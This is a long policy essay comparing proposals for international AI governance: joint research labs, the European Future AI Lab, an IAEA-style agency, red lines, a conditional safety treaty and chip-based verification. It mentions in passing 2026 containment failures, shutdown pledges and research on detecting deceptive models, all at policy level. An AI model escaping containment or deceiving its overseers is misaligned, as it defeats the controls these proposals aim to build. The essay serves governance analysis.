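The AI Safety Project would study how models behave, how to train them to behave better, and how to run them safely once people are using them, which includes security, monitoring and responding to accidents. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the countries and companies most worried about AI would probably start the project, because perceptions of the risk vary around the world. Membership would widen later so that more countries recognise and use the results.

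The centre would publish its safety findings for everyone. Members could jointly own its other inventions, or license them cheaply, as CERN's members do. This would give governments a reason to join instead of waiting for free results. Safety findings and other inventions would overlap, since a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell.

The centre might draw safety researchers away from the companies, which need their own safety experts. Researchers may also understand a model better when they work beside the people building it. The paper suggests giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory roles at the centre. It leaves open whether the project would be the best way to make AI safer, partly because the companies might lose researchers and partly because developers may refuse to give the project adequate access to their models.

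The centre also couldn't make anyone use its findings. The paper gives standard-setting and compliance monitoring to a separate international organisation. Until that organisation exists, a national regulator would have to turn the centre's research into binding rules for companies. The research centre therefore needs existing regulators more than the other two plans do, and is also the least threatening to them.

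### A lab for countries caught between the US and China

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published its blueprint in November 2025. The 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, are mainly concerned with who controls the technology. They use "bridge powers" to mean countries that have good researchers, data and computing facilities but can't afford to stay at the frontier alone.

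They argue that these countries have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier's government can restrict the service, steal data or impose worse terms of trade. If they limit their use of foreign models, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

Sharing a lab makes financial sense because training a model costs the same however many countries use it. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost about $21 billion, up from $3 billion. It warns that its method for these projections has significant limitations.

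The blueprint rejects two cheaper options. Countries could download open models, but licences can restrict their use (Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications), and the US or China could stop companies from releasing the most powerful models openly. A country could also back a national company, but it would duplicate costs that others are paying.

This comparison is adapted from *An Airbus for AI*, a policy brief from Public AI (2025), which proposes an international public-private frontier lab for countries such as Canada, Japan and those in Europe. Airbus began as a consortium of European companies in a market that American firms dominated, and it is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer. Airbus is a closer precedent than CERN for a lab that has to compete, but its industrial success offers governments little guidance on safety.

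Under the Oxford plan, most of the work would take place at a few core sites, fewer than there are member countries, so that enough good researchers work together. Members could contribute different things and receive licensing rights in proportion to their contributions. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Companies in member countries would get cheap access to the models and build products on them, much as they use public roads and utilities.

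Safety is a real but secondary goal of the plan. Responsible development is one of the lab's strategic goals and a way to recruit researchers who distrust corporate labs. According to the plan, high-value industries won't use AI widely until they can rely on it, so a trustworthy model would sell. This gives the lab a commercial reason to prevent ordinary failures, but less reason to limit dangerous abilities that customers want, and the plan lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits to members. It sets no condition under which the lab would stop training.

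### Merging the frontier efforts

Brundage would go much further and gradually bring the leading companies' most advanced work into one civilian project. The order of the steps is the most important part of the plan:

1. Companies and governments jointly design and build very secure chips and data centres. Government agencies regularly try to break in.
2. Companies look for faults in each other's models, and outside scientists study the most capable ones in a secure setting. Everyone agrees on a single policy for when training may continue.
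3. Participants combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to train AI that goes well beyond human abilities.
4. The project gives the world access, mostly to weaker versions, and uses the strongest AI on hard scientific problems.

Security comes first because thieves would otherwise have a single, very valuable target. Safety comes before scaling because scaling, the third step, is the most dangerous. Brundage expects the merger to speed up progress in AI abilities, so going ahead with it when the safety work is only half done could leave the world worse off.

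Companies and countries could start with small commitments and increase them over time. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Participants could also sign contracts that bind them only once enough others have signed. The project would begin with friendly countries, like Belfield's US-led partnership of allies, although Brundage says the project can't postpone the question of China for long.

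Companies might join partly because, as Brundage suggests, they could see the project as protection against nationalisation or being regulated out of business. If so, the plan depends on governments that could credibly impose strict rules on their own. National oversight would then help set up the merger, even if the merger later replaced much of that oversight. The companies would probably also need special permission under antitrust law.

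The main benefit of a joint project would be more time to solve safety problems. A project well ahead of everyone else could pause to solve one without losing its lead, while companies at similar levels find it hard to pause. The pause could last only until outsiders caught up. Some abilities, such as designing a new biological weapon, may also be dangerous whoever is ahead. Brundage accepts this and proposes using the project's AI to strengthen society's defences.

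Brundage also accepts a comparison with the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One difference is that AI started in private companies instead of a military programme. Another is that few firms can make the most advanced chips, and they all need a machine made by a single Dutch company, ASML. Having so few suppliers would help governments detect or block a rival project, but it doesn't give them a reason to join the international one.

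### A joint laboratory or an American "Manhattan Project"

Part of the case for a joint project is the fear that one government will otherwise build AGI alone. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares this idea with a laboratory that several countries would run together. The paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, weighs the advantages and disadvantages of each and then concentrates on how a joint laboratory should work. Its design draws on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, and covers how to prevent leaks of sensitive information and respond if the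 work reveals a threat to global security.

Laboratories that handle deadly viruses are in one respect a better precedent than CERN. Their staff assume that the material could escape, and they organise the building and every procedure around that possibility. The 2026 AI incidents were failures of containment, which CERN's physicists don't have to worry about. The comparison is weaker on money, because a company can sell access to a dangerous model, while a laboratory can't sell access to a virus.

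Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adds regulated private companies and a UN-led project to the comparison. Forethought tentatively recommends a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The project would share its benefits widely with countries outside it. Forethought thinks this version is unusually feasible and would be much less likely to end in catastrophe than a US-only project.

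The argument for a joint project over a purely national one is persuasive, because partner governments can object to a reckless decision. But the United States has private labs and an informal system of government approval rather than a national AGI project, so a joint project has to be better than regulated companies to be worth building now. That is harder to show, because competing companies already limit each other's power to some extent. A joint project would become much more attractive if Washington decided to merge the labs into a national project of its own.

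None of this ends the race between the United States and China. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that both governments back a single lab, which they hope would be the best in the world. Their plan fits the theory of prize-sharing better than any project among allies, but it requires the most from governments that distrust each other.

### The European Future AI Lab

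On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint AI lab with the European Commission's support. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, calls it the European Future AI Initiative and describes a non-profit research lab that combines public computing power with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it the European Future AI Lab and reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

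The lab begins with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners, including AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating governments also plan to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years. GPUs are the processors that train and run AI models, and this amount equals about 11,400 of them running day and night, less than half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer.

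These resources would support a serious research institute, but they are a small fraction of the Centre for Future Generations' estimate for a frontier developer. The lab's backers seem to recognise this. They promise research that would pay off too slowly for venture capital, needs too much computing power for a university, and goes beyond large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots.

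The Élysée says the lab is meant to keep AI talent in Europe, make scientific breakthroughs, create start-ups and strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. Safety is not among these founding aims. Telecompaper describes the project as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that European leaders were already worried that foreign governments could use such dependence against Europe.

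The new lab is mainly a bid for independence. It shows that several governments can agree to pool money and computing power for AI, which sceptics of a "CERN for AI" had reason to doubt, but it isn't evidence that they will do so for safety. The lab has the European base and pooled resources that the Centre for Future Generations proposed in its plan for trustworthy AI, but trustworthy AI is not yet the lab's stated purpose.

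The lab's members can still change this. They intend to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets several EU countries jointly own and run a project, and the European Commission has promised to speed up approval. The founding countries could reserve some of the computing time for safety research, or require outside tests before the lab releases a powerful model. Either commitment would be stronger evidence of a safety mission than a general promise to develop AI responsibly.

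The commitment to open science would make it easier for outside researchers to check the lab's work and build on it. But open release would give up the control over copying that Brundage puts first. That risk is small while the lab is well behind the leading companies, and would grow if the lab succeeded.

### Would one project have too much power?

A single project that controlled the most capable AI would have no equally powerful rival to restrain it. Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, the plan for one lab and a global moratorium, explicitly includes this in its design. A leader who took control of such a facility, or a thief who copied its work, would gain far more than from any one of today's labs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a central project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement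 does.

Brundage replies that a project can keep its AI in one place while many people share control of it, which he calls "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities". Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour and decide how much risk to accept. The biggest decisions would need approval from more parties. Randomly chosen citizens could make some of them, so that a country with a secret AI project couldn't use its vote to slow down the joint one. His precedents include CERN and electricity companies.

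These precedents only partly support the idea. An electricity monopoly serves the public tolerably well because a government can fine it, set its prices or break it up. No similar authority would oversee a project run by the world's most powerful states. CERN's members can share control fairly easily because none of them could use a particle accelerator to dominate the others. A merged AI project's voting rules would have to work under much greater pressure, which is a good reason to test them on shared security and safety work first.

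The objection is weak against the other two plans. A research centre would have influence but no frontier model of its own. A bridge-power lab would add another centre of AI development to a field that American and Chinese developers dominate. The Oxford blueprint adds that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else.

### Would a new lab add another competitor?

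A lab that countries set up to keep pace with the United States and China adds another competitor to the AI race, even if its founders care about safety. Statements at the European lab's launch support this worry. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes President Emmanuel Macron telling the Paris gathering that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race". Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that Mistral AI, Airbus, BMW and five other companies separately promised there to speed up AI development in Europe.

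Supporters reply that a public lab can compete differently. The Oxford blueprint says its lab would be useful without leading the field. Because the lab wouldn't have to chase short-term profit, it could try methods that companies neglect. Other labs might also have to become more responsible to keep their best researchers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* argues, more speculatively, that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI might calm a race between great powers, because falling behind would have less serious consequences. The coalition could also give experts an early look at threats that other models were likely to pose.

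The reply is convincing for a small lab doing unusual research. With about 11,400 processors, the European lab won't give OpenAI or Google much reason to hurry. The reply is less convincing for the lab the Oxford authors want. If members are to stop depending on foreign models, their own models must stay close to the best, and every advance by an American company will create pressure to catch up. The lab could also spread dangerous abilities by sharing its models widely, a risk that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises for any body that distributes powerful AI.

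A merged project could ease the race if most of the leading developers joined. If only some did, the others would face a larger and faster rival. The research centre would largely avoid this problem because it would not build a rival frontier model.

### Can a joint body move fast enough?

International projects usually take years to produce anything. CERN's founding states signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. AI models change far more in four years than particle physics did. The EU's recent record is only slightly more encouraging. The Oxford blueprint expected the EU to have five AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, by 2027. But McNeil reported that the Commission didn't invite bids until July 2026, when it offered €10 billion towards seven of them.

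Supporters answer with proposals for faster management. The Oxford paper proposes that member governments set the direction and leave daily decisions to appointed leaders. It concedes that projects such as CERN would need significant changes to serve as a model for AI. Brundage admits that a merged project could turn into a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would limit it to jobs that companies can't do better and plan in advance how to close it if it failed.

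Starting with fewer members would help too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* makes this point about international standards, where a small group of countries might deal with urgent risks before a wider group agrees. The European lab similarly involves seven countries instead of the EU's 27. If it opens on schedule, it will begin work at least a year before most of the SAFE AI Act could take effect.

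Speed matters less for some of this work than for the rest. If a research centre took three years to find a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, the method would still be valuable, provided it worked on the models in use by then. A lab trying to match the best companies would fall behind if it moved that slowly.

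## The case for an international agency before any joint project

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, argues that if a catastrophe could be months or a few years away, the priority is to stop companies from taking the worst risks. A safety method that takes three years to find is useful only if nothing irreversible happens first. The essay proposes that governments agree on red lines now, then set up an agency like the IAEA to check that everyone respects them. It argues that a joint laboratory would only take attention away from that work.

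The argument assumes that catastrophic risk may be near and that AI safety is short of enforcement and political will more than it is short of research. The author accepts that readers who reject either premise might reach a different conclusion.

### Is enforcement what is missing?

The break-ins of summer 2026 support the second premise, because keeping a model off the internet during testing required no scientific discovery. Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), writes in online comments that several trackers show companies failing to apply existing safety practices. Segerie also complains that regulators have fined none of them, though the European Commission gained the power to do so only in August.

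Companies' promises haven't filled the gap. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA objected that the pledge has no means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Somebody with legal authority has to ask each company to show that its mechanism works, because more research wouldn't make the pledge enforceable.

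But enforcers soon face questions that only research can answer, such as how a model would behave in a situation nobody has tested. Segerie concedes that some research that would have helped with the EU's Code of Practice, the detailed guidance for companies under the AI Act, has come too slowly. So the premise holds for known failures such as poor isolation but is much weaker for dangers nobody can measure.

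If the danger is months away, an international agency would also arrive too late. Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention throughout the 1980s, and it took effect only in 1997. Such a short timeline favours emergency national orders like the ones Washington used in the summer. The case for starting with an agency is strongest if the danger is several years away, which would leave time for a quick treaty but not for slow research.

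### The dilemma for joint projects

According to the essay, a "CERN for AI" would help most if it merged the leading labs and was combined with a pause, but that isn't politically realistic. A new public lab is realistic, but it would start too far behind to do much for safety.

The author thinks that even Mistral, a French developer well behind the leaders, would refuse to merge. Brundage's plan shows that support for a merger is a little more common than the essay suggests. In January an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. "I think so," Hassabis replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). A chief executive can safely say this if he expects a rival to refuse. The promise would mean more if someone could check that every company had stopped, which is an argument for the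 agency.

The essay's own proposal also has to be realistic. A binding treaty on red lines needs the consent of governments that are racing each other, and of an American president who opposes federal legislation at home. The author replies that creating an institution is much easier than merging rival companies, and notes that the EU set up its AI Office fairly smoothly. The comparison has some merit, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission and could rely on the powers of an existing government, while a global agency would start without any.

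The evidence for the other half of the dilemma is better. The European Future AI Lab has far too little money to catch the leaders, and its founders didn't set it up for safety. But a research centre avoids the dilemma because it is realistic and wouldn't try to catch up with anyone. The author objects that a centre without power over companies wouldn't change their incentives. This objection depends entirely on the premise about enforcement, so someone who thinks regulators lack reliable tests can reject it.

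A joint project is a distraction only if it also takes something away from the agency. The author admits in a comment that the two ideas run in parallel. The agency is popular among people who work on AI safety, and the joint lab is popular in European industrial policy. In September, leaders of Finland, Germany and the Netherlands signed a statement asking UN members to explore an international AI institution. In December, the same three countries helped launch the European lab, so they have started on both, though they may still neglect one.

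### Red lines first

A government might set a red line by promising never to let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. It might also forbid anyone to build a model that can copy itself onto other computers without permission. Supporters hope that countries with very different AI laws can still agree on a few such bans.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that Segerie initiated and the essay's author helped to draft, put this idea to governments in September 2025. More than 200 world leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts signed it, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). They asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. That deadline is less than four weeks away, and no such agreement appears close.

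The essay still argues that there is momentum. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development must not cross a red line. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. In a parallel statement, 27 countries and the EU listed criteria for judging such risks, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* noted that the statement was not specific. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. So far they agree mostly on which dangers to address. Every government can oppose engineered plagues without accepting a particular test result as proof that a model could help to make one.

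Under Trump's June executive order, the National Security Agency defines a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities and shares it with developers. Other governments can't agree to that threshold because it is classified.

The Global Call's drafters left out a request for an agency mainly to attract more support, because "IAEA for AI" sounded technocratic to non-specialists. Yet the author believes that red lines matter only if an independent body can verify compliance. The campaign therefore won some of its support by postponing the hardest part of the plan, setting up that body.

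### What the precedents show

The essay cites three precedents for agreeing on rules first and building the institution afterwards. They support it to different degrees.

The EU passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold, and the AI Office is now working out the details with outside experts. But the Act itself banned some uses of AI and set a compute threshold, and the Commission had created the AI Office a few months before the Act's final adoption. Most importantly, the EU already had courts and the power to fine companies.

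The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is better evidence for starting with an incomplete agreement. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals. The Protocol added them in 1987, and governments later tightened them as scientists learned more. However, the Vienna Convention mainly committed countries to cooperate on research and monitoring, so joint science came before the cuts. The Protocol also has no inspectors, and countries report their own figures.

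With nuclear weapons, the agency came before the treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) dates the IAEA's founding statute to 1956 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which expanded the agency's role, to 1968. The essay would have done better to rely on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons and created the inspectorate at the same time. It mentions the convention only as an example of pairing a ban with verification. Governments can evidently begin with an incomplete agreement, but these cases don't show that the ban must come before the agency.

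### Inspecting companies or certifying countries

An international agency could come before a joint project but not before national oversight, because it would depend on national regulators. In the nuclear system, each country keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare those accounts with what they find. An AI agency would similarly need someone in each country to register large data centres, collect incident reports and order a company to stop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would also have an agency harmonise and monitor national rules.

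Direct inspection is risky for a country with leading AI companies because inspectors who see how a lab trains its models could take the method back to their own country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes reducing this risk through jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies countries and leaves companies to national regulators. The paper models its proposed International AI Organization on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well countries supervise aviation, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses national controls on money laundering.

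The system would work as follows:

1. Member countries agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted the standards and enforces them.
3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.
4. After a transition period, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified.

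The last step solves a common problem with sanctions, which is that many countries usually have to act together to punish a rule-breaker, and each hopes the others will bear the cost. Here the punishment would be automatic, and countries would have to act together to block it. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. A small group of countries could start the scheme, and according to the proposal, negotiators could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit.

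Certification could help stop a small country from becoming a haven for badly supervised labs. It would work less well against the United States, whose models everybody uses. So many products now involve American AI that a ban on importing them would probably hurt the members more than the United States. The organisation would also know only what national regulators knew, so it would miss any incident that a company had failed to notice in its own records.

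### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and then wrote their own, a conditional AI safety treaty. Training a model with more computation than a set threshold would trigger audits. If the audits found unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause the model's development. A company that satisfied the auditors could continue, whereas Conjecture's MAGIC plan would forbid all private labs from training above the plan's computation limit.

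The treaty sets no number for the threshold. AI safety institutes around the world would choose one, revise it as the technology changed, and add other measures if computation proved a poor guide to danger. Above the threshold, a developer would face three kinds of audit:

- *Model audits.* Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development, with at least some access to its inner workings.
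- *Security audits.* Accredited private firms could check the developer's defences against theft and intrusion.
- *Governance audits.* Accredited private firms could also check how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.

The developer would have to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable. The institutes could ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. American nuclear regulators, for example, want the chance of damage to a reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, so for now the institutes would have to rely on judgement.

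Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use. An international institution might carry out inspections, but each government would remain responsible for pausing models in its own territory. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and, according to the proposal, would need both the United States and China to be effective. An international research institute would not be exempt, so a joint lab would have to pass the same audits as a private company. This removes one of the worries about governments owning a frontier developer.

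The treaty is weaker on trust between governments. Secrecy rules may allow only the American institute to fully examine an American model, so other countries would have to accept its results. An institute that answers to a government eager to win a race might judge very few risks unacceptable.

### The Call for Control

In September 2026 a group of governments asked for something more modest. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

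1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

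On 21 September the statement had 22 signatories: the president and prime minister of Finland, one leader or minister from each of 19 other countries, and the president of the European Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a press release from the same day, describes them as 22 leaders from 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day later, lists the total as 21 countries plus the Commission. The higher figure may come from counting Finland twice or from a late signature, since the statement remained open. Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates had signed, but the United States and China had not.

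This is useful political support for an agency, but much weaker than the essay calls for. The signatories named no red line and set no deadline. They asked UN members only to "explore" an institution, and gave it no power to stop a company. Their reference to existing mechanisms also leaves room for developing voluntary standards through existing organisations. Some of the researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review prefer this approach because they expect treaty talks to take too long.

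### Could governments agree on a limit and check it?

Proposals for international agreements set compute thresholds that differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Scholefield and colleagues found limits ranging from 10²¹ training operations, in a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model that few people now consider dangerous, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about 300 times the lower limit. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the computation that developers use after the main training run. Any limit would need frequent revision, because better methods produce the same abilities with less computation.

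Supporters can fairly reply that speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too. A rough number is good enough for deciding which models to audit, since a mistake means an unnecessary inspection. But it is a poor basis for a permanent ban, which could stop harmless work or miss a small but dangerous model.

Bans on particular capabilities avoid this problem but are harder to define. When a critic complained that the Global Call didn't say what its red lines were, Segerie replied that its FAQ gave examples. Segerie also conceded that some red lines proposed elsewhere are "pretty useless" and that some might do harm.

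Governments would then have to detect violations. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, object that nuclear technology and AI are very different. Inspectors can detect stolen uranium by weighing what is left, but this kind of check doesn't work for a model's weights because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The usual answer is to track computing hardware instead. Scholefield and colleagues rank four methods from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing, inspections, and monitoring devices built into chips. The first two can help find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Devices built into chips might show this, but in 2025 they still needed research, and governments might have to replace or modify chips already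 in use.

Detection may not be enough either. An article in Lawfare warns that plans for an AI agency must account for the difficulties that the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate had with Iran, Syria and Russia. In Syria, for example, inspectors supervised the destruction of the government's declared chemical weapons, and later blamed its forces for further attacks. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage proposes giving an AI agency access to computing supply chains and the right to inspect large data centres, but concludes that it still couldn't prevent international crises over AI by itself.

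Segerie also doubts that a standards body regulating both the United States and China would have enough power, and thinks a pause based on computation would be far easier to enforce than a system that judges whether each company complies. This suggests a narrower agency that counts chips and looks for very large training runs, leaving the harder judgements to national regulators. This is probably the most practical version of the proposal, because inspectors would have some chance of finding what they look for. But it would do little about models that are already trained, including those that companies keep for internal use.

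An agency that also wanted to ban capabilities would need scientists to work out how to test for them. Small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score, and the UK institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe. A model that answers difficult biology questions may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. In Scholefield and colleagues' review, the researcher Luca Righetti suggests working backwards from a result that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Scientists would have to design a safe version of that trial, run it and repeat it for new models.

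The IAEA has its own laboratories near Vienna, where staff analyse samples that inspectors bring back. An AI agency could borrow researchers from national institutes at first. But a government whose leading company had failed a test would challenge the method, especially if a rival country's institute had designed it. The agency could defend the method more easily if scientists from several countries, including the company's own, had developed it together.

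## The case for running both, with divided tasks

Supporters of running both efforts want governments to regulate AI companies and fund a joint international project, with a separate job for each. A national regulator can force a company to hand over a model, but it may not know how to test for the dangers that matter most. A joint project could develop those tests, along with safety standards, but it would have no power over companies, so regulators would have to require the tests. Many regulators could use the same tests, and companies wouldn't have to prove the same thing differently in each country.

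The two efforts also suit different dangers. Regulators can act now on known failures, while researchers work on dangers that nobody can yet measure. Regulators also receive incident reports, which show researchers what to study next. A government that chose only one effort would be less prepared if the other kind of danger came first.

Chinese and Western AI scientists backed a similar combination in a 2024 statement from Venice, reported in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They recommended agreements between states for emergencies, a framework under which developers must show that powerful models are safe, and independent global research on safety and verification. National regulators would have to enforce the framework, while the research would need money from many countries.

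The argument assumes that regulators will use what the joint project finds, and that the two won't hinder each other, for example by competing for staff. Its supporters disagree about whether the joint project should assess risks or build frontier models.

### Crash tests and the research-regulation cycle

Frazier describes a cycle in which researchers study a technology's risks, experts turn the findings into recommendations that policymakers can understand, and regulators put the recommendations into law. Regulators then fund research on the remaining questions. So although Frazier would start with research, the cycle needs a regulator to complete it.

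In American car safety, for example, insurers and governments collect accident reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded non-profit, and the federal road safety regulator use these reports to design crash tests. The regulator updates its safety standards in response, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests. Fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run the institute's tests, which suggests that a small, expert team can have a large influence.

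The cycle began only after cars had been killing people for decades. Insurers eventually paid for research because safer cars meant fewer claims. Frazier expects that governments will have to pay for the equivalent research on AI.

The institute can also buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer. AI researchers can't get an unreleased model this way, so they need a regulator at the start of the cycle to get them access, as well as at the end.

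Frazier argues that research on AI risks should be international because it needs money, expertise and independence. The planners of a proposed US research facility, the National AI Research Resource, wanted $2.6 billion to set it up and nearly $1 billion a year to run it. It would have served about 19,000 users, all in the United States or affiliated with American organisations. Its purposes included keeping America ahead in AI, and that aim could have pushed aside research on risks.

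Even a rich country may abandon an expensive scientific project. In 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider, a $5 billion particle accelerator, while CERN was working on a similar machine at about an eighth of the cost.

The argument from independence is weaker, because international bodies also depend on governments. Frazier's own example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which lost nearly half its annual operating budget when the Trump administration withdrew about $2 million in 2017.

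Despite that weakness, Frazier thinks the IPCC is a more realistic model for AI than CERN. CERN's founders agreed on a clear purpose with no military use, and several members closed their own physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to CERN. Governments that see AI as a source of military and economic power are unlikely to do the same. The IPCC's experts review published work instead of doing original research. Its 195 member governments help shape the reports, which makes the reports harder for those governments to reject.

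This process is slow. One round of assessment drew more than 142,000 comments, and the IPCC usually leaves six or seven years between assessments. Frazier accepts that an AI panel would have to work much faster, and that it couldn't rely on volunteers as the IPCC does.

The United Nations now has a body much like this, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026 (Global Issues, *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*, 2026). At the launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres told governments "do not wait." The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had recommended pairing a UN report with a more technical, independent one. Carnegie said the two teams could share advisers and staff, but warned that too close a connection might slow the independent report.

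Such a panel reviews published research, so it can tell regulators which dangers experts agree on, but not whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous. To find that out, regulators also need people who can design a test and run it on the model.

### Belfield's four institutions

The fullest design for running both is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge wrote in 2024 and posted in 2025. It proposes four institutions that would grow in phases over years or decades.

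| Institution | Main task | Phases, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Oversee frontier training and releases | Risk assessments before training; stronger security; reports on data centre use, then audits; release gates |
| International AI Agency | Harmonise national rules and check compliance | First evaluations by national safety institutes; closer work between the institutes; shared safeguards agreed at summits; monitoring; trial inspections of data centres |
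| Secure Chips Agreement | Keep the best AI chips out of countries that reject the safeguards | A register of chips; records of each owner, with random audits; controls built into chips; a ban on large sales to countries outside the agency |
| US-led allied partnership | Build frontier models | Agreement on a pilot; a first frontier model; larger investments; absorption of other projects; agreements with adversaries |

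Under domestic regulation, a company would start by telling its government about a planned frontier training run. Later it might have to make a case that the run was safe, and eventually get permission, as companies do for rocket launches. To catch secret runs, an auditor could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded late might be running undeclared work. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

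Security would become stricter as models became more capable. Belfield uses a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a determined state requires level four or five, and companies may need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach level five.

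The International AI Agency, like the IAEA, would both spread the benefits of a technology and guard against its dangers. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would certify countries, whereas this agency would also monitor companies and data centres. The agency would leave inspections until last because governments and companies resist them. The IAEA agreed a standard text for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. In the 1990s American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied against checks under the treaty banning biological weapons. Belfield suggests AI inspectors could limit themselves to checking randomly chosen chips for tampering.

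Countries that joined the Secure Chips Agreement would stop exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that failed the agency's checks. This rule is modeled on an article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips. Manufacturers could add features that reveal a chip's location, stop buyers from linking chips into a large cluster, or shut a chip down unless a supervisor regularly renews its permission. Several governments could also each hold part of a digital key, so that a training run couldn't begin until all of them agreed.

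In an allied partnership, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield thinks the programme that built the F-35 fighter is a better precedent than CERN, because frontier AI has military uses. The United States leads that programme, and allies share the costs in return for work and access. Belfield acknowledges that it is also notorious for delays and overspending.

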